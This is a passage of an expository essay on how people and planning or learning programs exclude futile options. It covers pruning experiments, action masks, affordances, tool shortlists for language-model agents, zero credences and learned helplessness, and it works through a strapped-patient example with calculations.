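Once people have some options in mind, they still have to decide how far to follow each one. Huys and colleagues gave 46 volunteers a planning game with six boxes on a screen. From each box, volunteers could press either of two keys to move to a different box, and each move won or lost them some money. They planned sequences of two to eight moves, and there were 256 possible sequences of eight moves. Some moves brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140.

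In the group that lost 140, volunteers could ignore everything beyond a large loss, because an equally good sequence always avoided it. In the group that lost 70, ignoring what came next cost them money, because a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 leaves a profit of 70. Volunteers in all three groups tended to stop searching at a large loss, even though this cost the other two groups money. They often searched past a large loss when they had few moves to plan, but did so less often when it came deep in a long sequence.

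Huys and colleagues compared several mathematical models of how the volunteers planned. A model that examined every sequence to the end correctly predicted 77% of choices. The best model, which included extra pruning after large losses, predicted 91%. Volunteers also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this didn't account for the pruning. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* replicated the main result and found no difference in pruning between depressed and healthy participants.

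Huys and colleagues regard this pruning as a reflex. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* offers an explanation based on the value of computation. A large loss makes a sequence unlikely to turn out to be the best, so examining the rest of it has little benefit. Simulated agents that reasoned this way pruned more often after larger losses, and less often when they had more working memory. This suggests that some human pruning may be sensible, but it doesn't explain why Huys and colleagues found no reliable difference in pruning between groups of volunteers who faced losses of different sizes. If the volunteers had been weighing the benefit of thinking further, those who faced the smallest loss should have pruned least.

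### Unlikely outcomes and necessary depth

People also seem to prune by probability. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) had 57 young adults and 50 older adults fly a spaceship between planets to collect fuel. At each of three steps, a player could move to the next planet for certain or jump to a distant one. In the easier condition, a jump reached its target 90% of the time and landed on each of two neighbouring planets 5% of the time. In the harder condition, these figures were 50% and 25%.

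A player who allows for every outcome must consider four branches at each step, or 4³ = 64 in all, while assuming that jumps always succeed reduces this to 2³ = 8. In simulations, this shortcut gave optimal results in the easier condition and 89% of optimal performance in the harder one. The models that best fitted the participants' choices used the shortcut and also assumed that people valued the risky jumps less than their probabilities justified.

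The participants ignored ways a jump could go wrong but kept the jump itself as an option, so this was not futility pruning, even though 5% is close to zero. Someone who used the same shortcut on an action that usually fails would treat it as certain to fail, and might then drop it.

Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, found more evidence that people adjust how much they plan. They analysed how 65 people played a puzzle game on their phones, including only people who had attempted at least 80 of its 90 puzzles. In each puzzle, players had a minute to collect all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, but others required planning up to eight gems ahead. People's first attempts usually resembled those of a program that planned exactly as far ahead as the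 puzzle required.

Most of this research concerns which actions to consider, but a person can also save effort by describing the situation less precisely. In an experiment in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 people learning how a system worked could choose to observe it in coarse, medium or fine detail. They chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine detail 38% and coarse detail 19%. The more often people chose medium detail, the more of their goals they tended to achieve. Jeffrey's marksman could also save effort by grouping together ways of holding the rifle that hardly differ.

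### Options known to be impossible

None of these experiments on choice separately tests options that people know to be impossible. The participants who imagined having had dental surgery could have cooked a moist dinner, and the zoo visitors could have gone to see the lions. Huys and colleagues' volunteers could reach every box beyond a large loss, and the unlikely landings in the spaceship game each had at least a 5% chance of happening. The gem puzzles did forbid some moves, but the researchers measured how far ahead people planned, not whether forbidden moves came to mind.

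*Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* describes earlier work in which children aged 6 to 8 had trouble picturing impossible events but not improbable ones. If adults also find it hard to picture impossible actions, such actions might come to mind less often than merely bad ones. But the children were judging events that someone else had described, not trying to think of actions to take.

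People may not reliably recognise which of their own options are futile. *Reaction time-related compression underlies overestimation of time-constrained reachability* concerns judgements about whether there is time to complete an action, such as crossing the street before the light changes. People tend to overestimate what they can reach in the time available, so a quick check of whether there is time would probably let through some actions that are bound to fail.

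A small change to Morris and colleagues' experiment with months could separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of low value. After everyone had learned the points, the researchers could tell half the participants that the computer would reject "February" and the other half that it would accept "February" but award no points. The answer would be worthless to both groups but impossible only for the first. If "February" came to mind less often in the first group, knowing that an option is impossible would help keep it out of mind more than knowing only that it is worthless.

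## How do planning and learning programs exclude actions that cannot work?

Programmers can look up the rule a program uses to exclude actions, whereas experimenters have to infer why a person left an option out. Programs that plan or learn mostly exclude an action by checking one of four things: whether its preconditions hold, whether a mask allows it, whether its value could be high enough, or whether it would have its intended effect. All four checks can stop the strapped patient from wasting effort on her right arm, but they give different results once pulling against the strap is useful.

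### Preconditions

A classical planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) introduced a format, kept by later planners, in which each action has preconditions and effects. Preconditions are facts that must hold before the program may use the action, and effects are facts that the action makes true or false. *PDDL2.1* (2011), a descendant of *STRIPS* that defines one of the standard planning languages, specifies when a state satisfies a precondition and how an action changes the state.

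The program's input is the list of actions, a full description of the starting state, and the goal. In each state it considers only the actions whose preconditions all hold, and it works out the next state by applying their effects. A planner for the patient could use these entries:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the right arm | Right arm down, strap loose | Right arm up, bell rings |
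| Unbuckle the strap | Strap fastened, buckle within reach of the left hand | Strap loose |
| Lift the left arm | Left arm down | Left arm up, lamp lit |

A precondition excludes an action only in the states where it would fail. The strap is fastened at the start, so the program excludes raising the right arm as a first step. But if the buckle is within reach, it can plan to unbuckle the strap and then raise the arm. Deleting "raise the right arm" from the list of actions would have ruled out this plan.

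"Raise the right arm" is a success description. This kind of description earlier gave the patient's worst option a score of 10, but it causes no problem here because the program uses it only in states where the strap is loose and the arm would go up.

Excluding actions this way depends on knowing the state. A classical planner assumes it knows the state, so it cannot represent a patient who thinks the strap is probably fastened. One remedy, as in Savage's table, is to list an attempt instead of the action. "Pull with the right arm" doesn't require a loose strap, and its effects depend on whether the strap holds.

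The method also depends on whoever writes the list. If the author forgets a precondition, the program will produce plans that fail. Nobody can list everything that might stop an arm from going up, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. The author also has to list side effects. The table has no entry for straining against the strap, so this program could never discover that straining was worthwhile.

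### Action masks

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Its actions are usually just commands, like those of Schwarz's robot, and it can send a command that does nothing. An action mask, which blocks certain commands, therefore prevents the program from trying an action, whereas the precondition on raising the arm ruled out raising it successfully.

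A neural network gives each action a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that economists use to model mistakes. The mask adds one term:

P(A) = exp(z(A) + m(A)) / Σ exp(z(X) + m(X))

Here z(A) is the network's score for action A, and the sum runs over every action X. The mask m(A) is 0 if A is valid in the present state and minus infinity if it isn't. Since the exponential of minus infinity is 0, the program never chooses an invalid action. In practice, programmers use a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, instead of minus infinity.

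Suppose a network controlling the patient's arms gives these scores:

| Command | Score | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the right arm | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Lift the left arm | 1 | 24% | 73% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 9% | 27% |

The mask also changes what the program learns. Suppose the program lifts the left arm and receives a reward of 1. Without the mask, the standard update raises the left arm's score in proportion to 0.76 and lowers the scores for the right arm and doing nothing in proportion to 0.67 and 0.09. With the mask, the left arm's score rises in proportion to 0.27, the score for doing nothing falls by the same amount, and the right arm's score doesn't change. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that this is still a correct update for the masked program. However,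 the network still gives the right arm a score of 2, so it hasn't learned that the arm is strapped down.

An alternative is to leave every action available and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the program tries an invalid one. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a simplified strategy game in which a worker harvests resources and carries them back to base. At each step the program chose a unit to command by picking a position on the map. Usually only two positions were valid, so a random pick was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map but about 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and averaged the results over four runs.

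| Map size | Return with a mask | Return with the best penalty | Return after training with a mask, then removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the largest penalty produced a return of 0. Programs trained with penalties often learned to avoid invalid actions without learning to harvest anything. The masked programs reached a return of 40, even though the mask covered only the choice of units and they could still send other kinds of invalid command.

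Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation of why programs without masks do badly. Imagine a corridor with a staircase at the end. The command "descend" fails everywhere in the corridor, so each update there lowers its score. The network uses many of the same parameters in every state, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the program hasn't reached yet. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the probability of descending on first reaching the staircase is at most

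e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push so far. With 43 actions, the limit starts at about 2.3%, and by the time K reaches 5 it is below 0.02%. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the measured probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames of training.

The best unmasked program eventually came close to the masked program in Craftax, earning 43.9 against 45.6, and it did slightly better in a simpler version of the game, earning 19.2 against 18.9. So a mask may greatly speed up learning but make little difference to the final result, at least when training is long enough for an unmasked program to catch up.

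When the mask was removed, the masked program's return in Craftax dropped from 45.6 to −0.9, a much worse collapse than Huang and Ontañón had seen. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict which actions were valid while it was learning to play. It earned 43.2 when its own predictions replaced the mask. With the true mask it earned 48.8, compared with 45.6 before, so learning about validity seems to have improved its play.

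Masks require reliable information about which actions are valid, at least during training. They also require an assumption about value. Zabounidis and colleagues assume that some valid action is always better than an invalid one. That is reasonable for a command to descend stairs that aren't there. It would be false for the patient if trying to move her arm counted as invalid because the arm wouldn't move, but the attempt triggered a sensor in the strap that called the nurse.

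### Bounds on value

A program can avoid this assumption by looking at value directly. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each action, and it drops action A if there is some action B for which

upper bound on A < lower bound on B

If the upper bound on action A's value is below the lower bound on action B's value, and both bounds are correct, B must be better.

The patient couldn't exclude straining without knowing how reliable her sensor was, because straining might be worth as much as 9. If the nurse tells her that the sensor works at most 30% of the time, straining is worth at most 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The lamp is worth 4, so she can then exclude straining.

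Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2003), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning such bounds from experience. The more often a program tries an action, the narrower the range of values that fits its results, until some ranges no longer overlap. A later version, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit*, gives the number of tries needed in the simplest case, where the program chooses repeatedly among n slot-machine arms. To find an arm within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to make a number of tries proportional to

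(n / ε²) × log(1/δ)

Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of tries.

However, the program has to try an action to learn that it is futile. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, a working button yields 0.8 on average, and a dead button always yields 0. If each range must be correct with 95% probability, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, implies that the program needs about 12 tries of each button before the ranges stop overlapping. A mask would have excluded the dead button without any tries. The ranges are also reliable only if the buttons stay the same. If someone repairs the dead button after the program has dropped it, the program will continue to exclude it.

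Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, adapted elimination to Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s. Players type commands, and the game often replies with something like "There are no trees to climb." The researchers trained one network to estimate the long-term value of each command and another to predict whether the game would reject it. The program drops a command in a given state if

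predicted rejection − margin of uncertainty > threshold

The prediction is roughly the probability that the game will reject the command. The threshold was 0.6, and the margin shrinks as the program gains experience with the command. It is easier to learn which commands the game rejects than how valuable a command is, because the game responds at once, while the points for a good move may come much later.

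With a list of 131 commands, Zahavy and colleagues' program scored 39 of a possible 350 points after a million steps and 44 after two million. An earlier program with about 150 commands had scored 13.5. With 1,227 commands, Zahavy and colleagues' program scored only 16, but an earlier program with about 500 had scored 8.8. Elimination made the long list manageable, but the program scored much higher with the short one. In an easier quest with 215 commands, it did about as well as a program that started with only the 35 relevant ones.

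Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their rule never drops a valid command. But the rule bounds a command's chance of rejection rather than its value, so it isn't safe in the way that comparing values is. They have to assume separately that no invalid command is ever part of the best way to play. That seems a fair assumption in a game like Zork, where a rejected command rarely achieves anything.

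### Learned affordances

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment makes possible for an animal. For example, water affords swimming to a fish. In *What can I do here?* (2020), Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues turned the idea into a definition that a learning program can use.

Planning and learning programs first give each action an intent, which is the result it should have in each state. The intent can be a probability distribution over possible next states. An action satisfies its intent in a state if the distance between the intended and actual distributions is at most ε, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much error to tolerate. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The affordances are the pairs of state and action that pass this test. The result doesn't have to be desirable, so a coffee machine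 affords making coffee even to someone about to go to bed.

The program can learn its affordances by trying actions, recording which intended outcomes each one achieved, and training a classifier to predict this in new states. When it plans, it treats every state-action pair outside the affordances as impossible.

Khetarpal and colleagues had programs plan routes through grids where moves failed half the time. Restricting the programs to affordances made planning significantly faster, especially on grids more than 15 squares wide. The restriction also helped programs that had to learn how the world worked. With little data, a medium-sized set of affordances gave the best plans, because a program that modelled every action modelled many of them badly. With more data, larger sets did better.

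In another experiment, a program learned to predict movement in a box divided by a wall. When the researchers tested a bigger step towards the wall than any in training, an ordinary model predicted that the program would pass through the wall. The version with affordances classified the step as one that would achieve nothing, so it did not use its model of movement. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to table-top robot tasks and uses a language model, instead of the earlier work's hand-designed programs, to predict the results of actions.

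The definition can exclude a valuable action, as the strapped arm shows. The intent of pulling with the right arm is that the arm goes up. While the strap holds, the probability of that is 0, so the distance from the intent is 1, and the test excludes pulling for every ε below 1, even if the strap contains a perfect sensor and pulling is worth 9. The test depends only on s, the chance of success, in the earlier formula for the value of an attempt, s × G − C + E. It leaves out the cost C and the side effects E, which alone determine the value of a futile attempt.

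Bounds on an action's total value account for every term in the formula. If the patient knows that straining is worth between 8 and 10 and lighting the lamp is worth between 3 and 5, she can rule out lighting the lamp.

| Method | What it checks | What happens to straining when the sensor is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Whether listed facts hold | It stays only if the author wrote an entry for it |
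| Action mask | Whether someone has marked the action as invalid | It goes if "invalid" means that the arm won't move |
| Rejection signal (Zahavy and colleagues) | How likely the action is to draw a rejection | It goes if the signal reports that the arm didn't move |
| Affordances | Whether the action achieves its intent | It goes |
| Bounds on total value | Whether another action must be better | It stays, and the lamp goes |

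Adding "call the nurse" to the list of intents would make pulling an option again, but someone would first have to know that pulling calls the nurse. Khetarpal and colleagues specify their intents in advance and leave for future work the long-term side effects of actions that match no intent.

The test can also remove attempts that might succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the strap has come loose, and there is no sensor, pulling is worth 4.5 and the lamp is worth 4. But pulling's distance from the intent is 0.5, so an ε of 0.4 would exclude pulling even though it is the better option.

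### What MuZero masks

Some programs leave invalid actions in place and learn to avoid them. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, masks invalid actions in one place, although people sometimes describe it as one of these programs.

AlphaZero had the rules of chess, Go and shogi built in, and used them to mask illegal moves at every position in its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, masks illegal moves only at the root of the search, which is the actual position on the board. There it can get the list of legal moves from the game. It applies no mask at the imagined positions further on because it has no such list for them.

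MuZero masks illegal moves at the root of its search, so it never plays one. Its training games therefore contain no illegal moves, and its network soon learns to give them a very low probability. The search favours moves with a high estimated value plus a bonus for those it has explored little. This bonus is proportional to the network's probability, so a move with a probability near zero gets almost no bonus, and the search rarely explores it below the root. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

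MuZero therefore learns to avoid invalid moves from their absence in its training examples, whereas the programs that Huang and Ontañón trained with penalties had to make such moves first.

The design depends on a search guided by the network's probabilities. *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the design doesn't suit some other search methods, such as those that don't explore the most promising moves first. It proposes training the program to predict directly which moves are legal instead.

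### Language-model agents

Programs built on language models often propose actions in ordinary text, so they can easily propose something impossible. According to *AutoHarness* (2026), 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition resulted from illegal moves. *AutoHarness* has the language model write code for rejecting invalid actions and improve the code when it makes mistakes.

Researchers have also returned to using preconditions to check plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checks language models' plans with a program that reports the first step to fail and which of its preconditions were not met.

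A check that screens commands before they run can miss invalid ones and reject valid ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such a check on 9,930 commands that an agent might type into a computer's command line. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10% of the valid ones. Checking the syntax and whether the program existed caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from checking the commands' optional settings against help pages, which are often incomplete.

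Agents also must choose among tools, such as functions for looking up a customer or cancelling an order. Describing every tool to the model uses a lot of text, so many systems show it only a shortlist. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) builds the shortlist from records of successful conversations. It finds past conversations in which an agent had made the same calls as in the current one, then ranks the tools that came next by how often agents used them and how similar those conversations were to the current one.

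GPT-5.4 chose the correct tool 61.9% of the time when it saw a shortlist of 5 tools, compared with 57.2% when it saw all 128, and it read 80% less text per step. The researchers corrected each wrong choice before the next step. When they left mistakes uncorrected, it completed 58.3% of tasks with shortlists and 58.2% with the full list, so the benefit was almost entirely that it had less text to read.

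A shortlist can improve or worsen a model's choices, depending on how the system draws it up. In a smaller environment, another model, Grok-4-20-reasoning, chose correctly 62.4% of the time from the full list and 70.8% from Kher and colleagues' shortlists of ten. Its accuracy was only 35.8% with shortlists of ten based solely on how well the tools' descriptions matched the conversation.

The agent in these tests could call any tool at any step, so no tool was futile in the sense of being unavailable. The shortlists removed tools that were probably wrong for the task. Even so, the agent's choices improved, which suggests that language models, like shoppers, can be swayed by options they have no reason to take.

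The best length for a shortlist of tools varies with the request. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to go down a ranked list of tools and decide when to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from the resulting shortlists, compared with 87.1% when it was always given five tools.

In a test with 50 candidate tools per request, a fixed list of five contained the right tool 64.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for flexible lists. But when the right tool ranked between sixth and twentieth, the fixed list never contained it, so the model could not have chosen it, however skilled it was. The flexible lists contained it in 16.7% of those cases.

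## What does it cost to be wrong that an option is futile?

Suppose a porter unbuckled the patient's strap while she slept. She is still certain that it holds, so every day she lights the lamp, which is worth 4, when she could ring the bell, which is worth 10. She loses 6 a day for as long as she stays in that bed. If she made the opposite mistake and tried to raise an arm that was still strapped down, she would get −1 instead of 4. She would lose 5 that day, but she would feel the strap and know by the next day that it holds.

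### Options that nobody tries

A person who overrates an option soon tries it and finds out, but a person who underrates one avoids it and so gets no results that could correct her. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell extends the idea in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* to learners who still try a poorly rated option, but less often than the others.

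If the robot that Schwarz describes stops sending a command because a glass wall is in the way, it will never learn from its own choices that someone has moved the wall. The program that keeps excluding a dead button after someone has repaired it has the same problem.

The patient can still get evidence in other ways. She might notice the buckle hanging open, or a nurse might mention it. Whether such evidence helps depends on how sure she was to begin with.

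### Why a credence of zero stays at zero

Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.02 that the strap is loose, and a nurse remarks that it looks undone. The patient thinks there is a 90% chance of hearing this if the strap is loose and a 1% chance if it isn't. The ordinary rule for updating on evidence replaces her old credence with her credence conditional on the remark:

Cr(loose | remark) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65

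Trying to raise her arm is now worth about 6.1, which is more than the lamp. If she had started at one in a million, four independent remarks of this kind would still have made her over 98% sure. If she had started at zero, the numerator would be zero, and no number of remarks would change her mind.

*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) quotes David Lewis's complaint that someone who gives zero credence to some possibilities "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence. Easwaran replies that the complaint relies on defining conditional probability as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. If conditional probability is basic, as Hájek proposes, learning a proposition that had zero credence can raise another proposition's credence above zero.

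This gives the patient little help. She already had some credence that a nurse would say the strap was undone, so hearing it can't change her mind about the strap. She also had some credence that the buckle would seem to be hanging open, because eyes can deceive, so if it did she would have to conclude that hers were deceiving her. She would need to learn something she had thought as unlikely as the loose strap, such as that her right arm was in the air, and the obvious way to learn that is to try to raise it.

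Real people usually just admit they were wrong. Easwaran suggests that giving up a certainty may need a different theory, belief revision, which covers how to withdraw a claim one had accepted. The patient can therefore give up her certainty, but not by the rule she uses to adjust her credence after ordinary evidence.

### Should zero be reserved for impossibilities?

Her certainty violates regularity, the requirement that a rational agent give zero credence only to what is impossible. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* distinguishes versions of this requirement by the kind of impossibility involved. The strictest version allows zero credence only for logical impossibilities, and a loose strap is logically possible.

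Tang gives three common reasons for the requirement. First, credences should reflect the strength of the evidence, and evidence for something that could be false can always be challenged. Second, no later evidence can raise a credence of zero. Third, a credence of zero seems to commit people to bad bets. If the patient is certain that the strap holds, she should apparently regard as fair a bet in which she pays $100 if it is loose and receives nothing if it isn't.

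Easwaran disputes the argument from betting. The bet has an expected value of exactly zero, but expected value need not be all that matters. A person who hasn't completely ruled out a loose strap can decline because she might lose and can't win, even if her credence in losing is zero.

One can apparently also be certain of some things without logical proof. Tang's examples include one's own existence and the fact that one is now having an experience of blackness. An omniscient being would be certain of every truth, and it seems odd to call such a being irrational. An infinitely fine dart thrown at random is a different kind of counterexample. As with Hájek's random point on the equator, it could hit a given spot, but the chance is smaller than any positive fraction. Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed giving such events infinitesimal credences, which are above zero but below every ordinary positive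 number. Easwaran objects that the distinctions infinitesimals add between credences don't correspond to anything in a person's state of mind. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek concludes that regularity is untenable when combined with the ordinary rules of probability.

A weaker version of regularity forbids zero probability only for possibilities compatible with what the agent knows or believes. Tang points out that this version would let someone who knows that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE be completely certain of it, which most defenders of regularity wanted to prevent.

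The strap is much more like the asteroid than like the dart or one's own existence, because buckles slip and porters undo them. So even if regularity is too strict as a universal rule, the counterexamples to it don't justify the patient in having a credence of exactly zero that her arm is free. She should allow some chance that it is, and what she should do next depends heavily on how large that chance is.

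### When one try is worth making

Suppose the chance is 0.02 and she expects to be in the bed for n days. She can spend today's turn on trying to raise her right arm. If the strap holds, she loses 5 today and goes back to the lamp tomorrow. If her arm is free, she gains 6 today and 6 on every later day. The expected gain from trying once, compared with lighting the lamp throughout, is:

0.02 × 6n − 0.98 × 5 = 0.12n − 4.9

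This is negative up to n = 40 and positive from n = 41. A patient who expects to leave within a month should light the lamp, and one who expects to stay for two months should try her arm on the first day. A table that covered only today would always rank the lamp, worth 4, above the attempt, worth −0.78, because it would leave out the later value of what she learns from trying.

In general, with a probability p that the arm is free, trying pays when n is greater than 5(1 − p) / 6p.

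| Probability that the arm is free | Shortest stay for which one try pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 day |
| 0.1 | 8 days |
| 0.02 | 41 days |
| 0.001 | 833 days |
| One in a million | 833,333 days, or about 2,280 years |
| 0 | Never |

At a credence of zero, the formula gives −5 for a stay of any length. Given her beliefs, the certain patient is therefore right never to test the strap, and ordinary evidence can't make her less certain. An infinitesimal credence would satisfy regularity but wouldn't change her decision, because no finite number of days would justify a try. A credence of one in a million is hardly better for someone with a human lifespan. An open mind helps her here only if her credence is large enough for the number of days at stake.

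The calculation assumes that one try settles whether the arm is free, that the arm's condition doesn't change, that the bell and the lamp keep their values, and that a day next month counts as much as today. If a free arm had a 5% chance of being strapped down again each night, she could expect at most 20 days' use of it. The expected gain would then be at most 0.02 × 6 × 20 = 2.4, which is less than 4.9, so trying would not be worthwhile however long she stayed.

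An easier test would make checking worthwhile for much shorter stays. If she could see the buckle by craning her neck, at a loss of 0.5, and still ring the bell or light the lamp the same day, the expected gain would be 0.12n − 0.5, which is positive for any stay of five days or more.

### Dogs that stopped trying

The best-known experiments on failing to use an option that works involved giving dogs electric shocks. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped dogs into a harness and gave them 64 shocks. Eight dogs could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received shocks of the same length but could not stop them by pressing the panel, and they typically stopped pressing it after about 30 shocks. A third group of eight was not put in the harness.

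A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. Each dog had ten trials. In each trial, the lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could end the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping within those ten seconds.

| Experience in the harness | Average number of failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
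|---|---|---|
| Shocks they could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Shocks they couldn't stop | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

When the experimenters tested those six dogs again a week later, five failed on every trial.

In a second experiment, with nine dogs in each group, some dogs learned to escape in the box before they went into the harness. This experience of control made them press the useless panels more often than dogs without it, and it also protected them from giving up later, when escape was possible. They then escaped about as well as dogs that had received no shocks in the harness.

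Seligman and Maier attributed the dogs' behavior to something close to a belief in futility. They proposed that the dogs had learned that nothing they did affected when a shock ended, and carried this expectation into the box. The expectation removed their incentive to try. It could also stop them from learning from a success, since some dogs jumped the barrier, escaped the shock, and then went back to sitting through later ones. Unlike the patient, an agent like that would not be convinced by a single success that the option works.

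Nearly fifty years later, the same two researchers reversed their theory. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) argue that passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals learn that they have control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) set out the evidence, most of which comes from male rats, in *From helplessness to controllability*. Shocks activate a group of cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, which makes the animal passive. When the animal can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells.

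When researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex of rats, the rats still learned to turn a wheel that stopped the shocks, but afterwards they became as passive as rats without control. Activating the same region protected rats without control from becoming passive. The new theory also explains why the passivity caused by inescapable shocks usually fades within two or three days, which would be surprising if the animals had learned a lasting lesson. However, control didn't protect female rats, and the commentary *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* argues that the evidence isn't yet enough to deny that helplessness is learned.

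Studies of people don't settle the role of belief either. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, found that people's failure to explore depended on how rarely exploring had been rewarded, not on how much control they thought they had. Hew and Bramley, in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, had 93 people try to keep a moving slider within a target zone by adjusting other sliders. Those who had little control in the first three rounds intervened less in the next three, when everyone had the same control. The size of the target zone, which affected how easily people earned rewards, made no detectable difference to this. Adding people's ratings of their control, together with several other measures, did not improve predictions of how often they intervened.

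These experiments show that animals and people can leave a working option unused after a period in which little they did had any effect, but not that they believed the option was futile, let alone were certain of it. The description of the patient's case includes that belief, so a nurse who wanted to help would start by giving her better information. If she were passive in the way the rats were, telling her that the strap was loose might not get her to move.

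### Rational, mistaken or deprived of an option?

Schwarz describes an agent who believes her options are A and B when they are really A and C. Both B and C would be better for her than A. A theory of what is rational given her beliefs shouldn't recommend C, because she doesn't know she can do it, but it shouldn't recommend B either, because she can't do it.

We can make the patient's situation match. Let A be lighting the lamp, B be summoning the nurse with a call button, and C be raising her right arm, which is now free. Summoning the nurse would be worth 7 to her, and she thinks the button will work, but someone has unplugged it. Her list of options includes B, which is impossible, and omits C, which she could do.

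Both entries describe successes. If she instead lists the attempts "press the button" and "try to raise my right arm", she is right that she can do both. She is wrong only about what would follow. She expects 7 from pressing the button, which is dead, and −1 from trying to raise her arm, which is free. On a theory that goes by her beliefs, she should press the button, which she can do and which is sensible to try. Schwarz's labels for commands have the same effect.

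Without the button, the patient lights the lamp, which is rational given her belief. Lighting it would be equally rational for a patient with the same mind and a fastened strap, which is the verdict Hedden wanted for his hiker and her doppelgänger. Whether the belief is reasonable is a separate question. If she saw a nurse fasten the strap last night, she has good reason to be confident, though not completely certain. Whether or not her belief is reasonable, trying to raise her arm was always one of her options, and she scored it too low.

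She does lose a better option if she deletes the attempt and never restores it. Suppose her credence in a loose strap starts at 0.02 and the nurse's remark raises it to 0.65. The attempt would now score about 6.1, but it is no longer on her list, so she lights the lamp for 4. Her beliefs are reasonable and she picks the best option on her list, but by her own standards the attempt would have been better. Schwarz's model excludes this mistake by requiring an entry for every command the agent could choose. An agent that has to prune its list can't meet that requirement, so it needs a way to restore entries.

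### Permanent and reviewable removal

The patient can be sure that the strap holds today without being sure that it will hold next week. Even if the patient were right to be completely certain about today, that would justify removing the attempt from the patient's options only until something might have changed.

Suppose the strap is fastened when she arrives for a stay of 100 days. Each night there is a 2% chance that it comes undone, and then it stays undone. The table compares her with a patient who always knows whether the strap is fastened, and gives the average loss over the whole stay. She can check by looking, which adds 0.5 to her loss each time, or by pulling, which adds 5 whenever the strap holds. Once she finds her arm free, she rings the bell every day.

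| How often she checks | Average loss if she looks | Average loss if she pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 345 | 345 |
| Every 20 days | 54 | 62 |
| Every 10 days | 27 | 44 |
| Every 5 days | 15 | 51 |
| Every 2 days | 14 | 108 |
| Every day | 22 | 213 |

Removing the attempt for good is by far the worst policy. Even pulling every morning, which means straining in vain about 42 times on average, is better. The best interval depends on how much effort the check takes. Of the intervals in the table, every two days is best for looking and every ten days is best for pulling.

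She can do better still if she knows what could undo the strap. Suppose only a porter ever undoes it. A porter visits at random, on average one night in ten, and leaves the strap undone after one visit in five, so the chance per night is still 2%. If she notices every visit and checks the buckle the next morning, her average loss falls to about 2.
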